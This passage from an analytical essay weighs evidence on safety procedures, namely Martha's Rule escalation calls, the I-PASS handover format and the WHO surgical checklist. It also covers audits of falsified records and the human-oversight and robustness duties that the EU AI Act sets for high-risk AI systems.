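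Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, teaching them to recognise their own fatigue, and maintaining their skill in the work itself. They also recommend software that slows people down at important moments. Drills serve some of the same purposes, as long as staff don't learn to predict when they will happen.

### Martha's Rule

Hospitals provide the best data on whether such policies reduce harm. Martha's Rule, a scheme in the English health service, gives patients and their families a second escalation route. If they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding, they can call for an urgent review. Staff can use the same route to bring in a different team. They must also ask patients at least once a day how they feel.

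Martha's Rule takes its name from Martha Mills, a 13-year-old girl who caught an infection in hospital that led to sepsis and killed her in 2021. Staff had not responded to the concerns her family raised. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if staff had moved her to intensive care earlier.

NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026) reports 19,177 Martha's Rule calls between September 2024 and July 2026. The scheme now covers 221 hospital sites. The 1,678 calls in July were a monthly record, but there are around 1.5 million admissions a month, so this was about one call for every 900 admissions.

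NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) reports that reviewers classed about a third of the first 13,481 calls as acute deterioration, meaning the patient's condition was getting worse quickly.

| Caller | Calls | Acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

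Of the 4,336 deterioration calls, 574 led to intensive care, another higher level of care, or specialists. Another 1,930 led to a different change in care, such as antibiotics, fluids or a scan, and 1,832 led only to advice. About 19% of all calls therefore changed the care of a deteriorating patient. Many of the other calls were about poor communication, and several hundred were about late tests or problems with medication.

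Hospitals already use an early warning score, calculated from measurements such as heart rate and temperature, to decide when a patient needs a review. Between June 2025 and March 2026, hospitals recorded a score before 2,255 deterioration calls, and 1,816 of these scores were too low to trigger a review. Reviewers changed the patient's care in 1,248 of those 1,816 cases. NHS England reasonably concludes that the scheme finds patients whom the score misses.

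It is harder to know how much harm the calls prevented. A call may have made little difference if ward staff would otherwise have started the same antibiotics an hour later, but it may have saved a life if they would have waited until morning. The figures include no similar group of patients without access to the scheme, so they can't be used to tell these cases apart. They also count calls rather than patients, and one patient can account for several calls.

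Calls rose from 248 in September 2024 to 1,180 in March 2026, but this does not show a growing benefit, because the number of sites reporting also rose by about half. NHS England warns against using the figures to compare escalation tools statistically. On its *Martha's Rule 2026/27* page, it also advises against comparing the reports there with earlier ones.

The counts also leave out everyone who needed to call but did not. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) reports that only 32% of 2,047 people surveyed in September 2025 had heard of the scheme. An interim evaluation at three hospital sites found barriers for people who are isolated, have cognitive impairments or do not speak English well. Patients and relatives there felt the scheme gave them a stronger voice, but hospitals needed to tell callers more clearly what happened after a call.

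A fairer test would compare deaths and late transfers to intensive care at hospitals with and without the scheme over the same months. The first hospitals opted in, so they may already have been better at listening. Choosing the starting order by lot would remove this bias, and the NHS could still do that for emergency departments, which have until March 2028 to join. The National Institute for Health and Care Research, which funds health studies in England, has promised a fuller evaluation.

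### The I-PASS handover

When a doctor's shift ends, she passes on information about each patient, and responsibility for their care, to the next doctor. I-PASS is a fixed order for this handover. The outgoing doctor covers how ill the patient is (illness severity), the patient's history (patient summary), what still needs doing (action list), and what might go wrong and how to respond (situation awareness and contingency planning). The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back (synthesis by receiver) so that the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

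The contingency plan is a small fallback policy, such as "if her blood pressure drops below 90, give fluids and call intensive care".

Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS at nine programmes for doctors in training in the United States and Canada. Their 2014 study covered 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable adverse events (avoidable injuries caused by care) fell from 4.7 to 3.3. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* reports these reductions as 23% and 30%.

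The researchers compared each hospital before and after the change but had no control group, so something else may have improved care during the same months. However, injuries that better care could not have prevented hardly changed (3.0 and 2.8 per 100 admissions), and these would probably have fallen too if the later patients had simply been healthier. The evidence for the whole programme is good, but the programme included training and observation as well as the new format, so the study doesn't show what the format would achieve alone.

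In a smaller study, *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, 70% of the staff who answered a survey thought that communication and safety had improved. But there was no significant difference in readmissions, infections, blood clots or delirium between the 1,012 patients treated before the I-PASS intervention and the 972 treated after it.

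Either the staff were too optimistic or the study was too small to detect an improvement. If 4% of patients had a complication before the change, a 30% drop would mean about 27 cases instead of 40, which could easily happen by chance. The study can't rule out the benefit that Starmer and colleagues found, but it shows why a hospital should not rely on staff opinion to measure harm.

Keeping the practice going is also difficult. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this the programme's most evident limitation. It cites a 2016 study in which an electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* adds that it is less clear whether more experienced doctors will keep using the format.

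### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud before, during and after an operation. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and counts the instruments before finishing.

*Surgical checklists* reports that the checklist reduced deaths in major surgery by 47% and complications by 36%. The figures come from a 2009 study that compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. Like the I-PASS study, this study had no comparison hospitals over the same period.

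The Canadian province of Ontario then introduced checklists across its hospitals, and Urbach and colleagues examined the results in 2014. Their study was the largest of the 13 in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, with 109,341 patients before the change and 106,360 after it. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

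The margin of error in the Ontario result runs from about 20% fewer deaths to 3% more, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from the checklist. But a 47% reduction would have brought the death rate down to about 0.38%, and a study this large would have detected that.

Other results are also mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, includes a British study of 965 orthopaedic patients. Complications fell from 8.5% to 7.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. In an American study of 6,935 patients, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but infections overall barely changed. That study tested seven types of surgery separately, and even if a checklist has no effect, seven independent tests have about a 30% chance of producing at least one apparently significant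 result.

The first hospitals may have gained more because they had more room to improve: their death rate after improving was still higher than Ontario's initial rate. They also had researchers helping them introduce the checklist. Ontario required hospitals to report how often they used it, and they reported near-universal use, but a completed form does not show that the team stopped to talk. A mandate seems to get the form completed more reliably than it changes what people do.

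These three programmes provide indirect evidence, because none was a fallback policy for a prison or an AI agent. They suggest that a written procedure can reduce harm when staff practise it and someone observes them, but that the same procedure may achieve little when an authority simply orders it.

### Paperwork, judgement and false records

One objection is that detailed policies replace judgement with paperwork. An officer may follow the table even when he can see it is wrong, or watch his form instead of the prisoner. If he checks 20 people every hour and spends a minute recording each check, he spends a third of his shift writing.

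Written policies should cover only what staff can't safely work out on the spot, such as who may open a door and how long to wait for someone else. An officer who isn't worried about losing his job for entering a cell can give more attention to the man inside. The policy should also let him depart from it if he explains why afterwards. Writing records takes time away from prisoners, so managers should stop requiring entries that nobody reads and let equipment record times automatically.

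The other objection is that staff falsify records, as they did on the unit where Jeffrey Epstein died, so requiring more records will produce more false ones. This is true if supervisors only check that every box is signed.

Checking a small random sample of entries against independent evidence is much more effective. If 5% of entries are false, comparing 60 with camera footage has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, because 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05. If only 1% are false, the chance drops to 45%, so the supervisor should repeat the check every month.

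Supervisors also influence whether staff have a reason to lie. If an officer gets into trouble for writing "check missed, dealing with a fight", he will write "check done" next time. An honest record of a missed check can show that two officers are doing the work of three, which a manager can fix, so supervisors should punish only false entries.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act includes duties on human oversight and robustness for high-risk AI systems. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the law has no separate definition of an AI agent, and that which duties apply depends on what an agent does and whose rights it affects. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that writes code usually is not.

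Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Cutting the power may therefore not be enough, for instance when an agent is halfway through moving a shop's customer accounts.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, whether these arise in the system or in its surroundings. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so the article permits fail-safe plans but does not require them.

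Article 14 relies on someone being present to press the button, and neither article sets a timeout or specifies what the system must do if its overseer doesn't answer. The US criterion for reactor protection systems is stricter because it requires the system to enter a safe or otherwise justified state whenever it loses power or its connection. A developer could reasonably argue that effective oversight under Article 14 already implies a plan for an absent overseer, but the text does not state this.

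Technical standards could fill the gap. Nannini and colleagues report that European standards bodies were drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight and another on accuracy and robustness, and aimed to finish both by the end of 2026. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on AI agents.

The duties do not apply yet. High-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, originally had to comply by 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.
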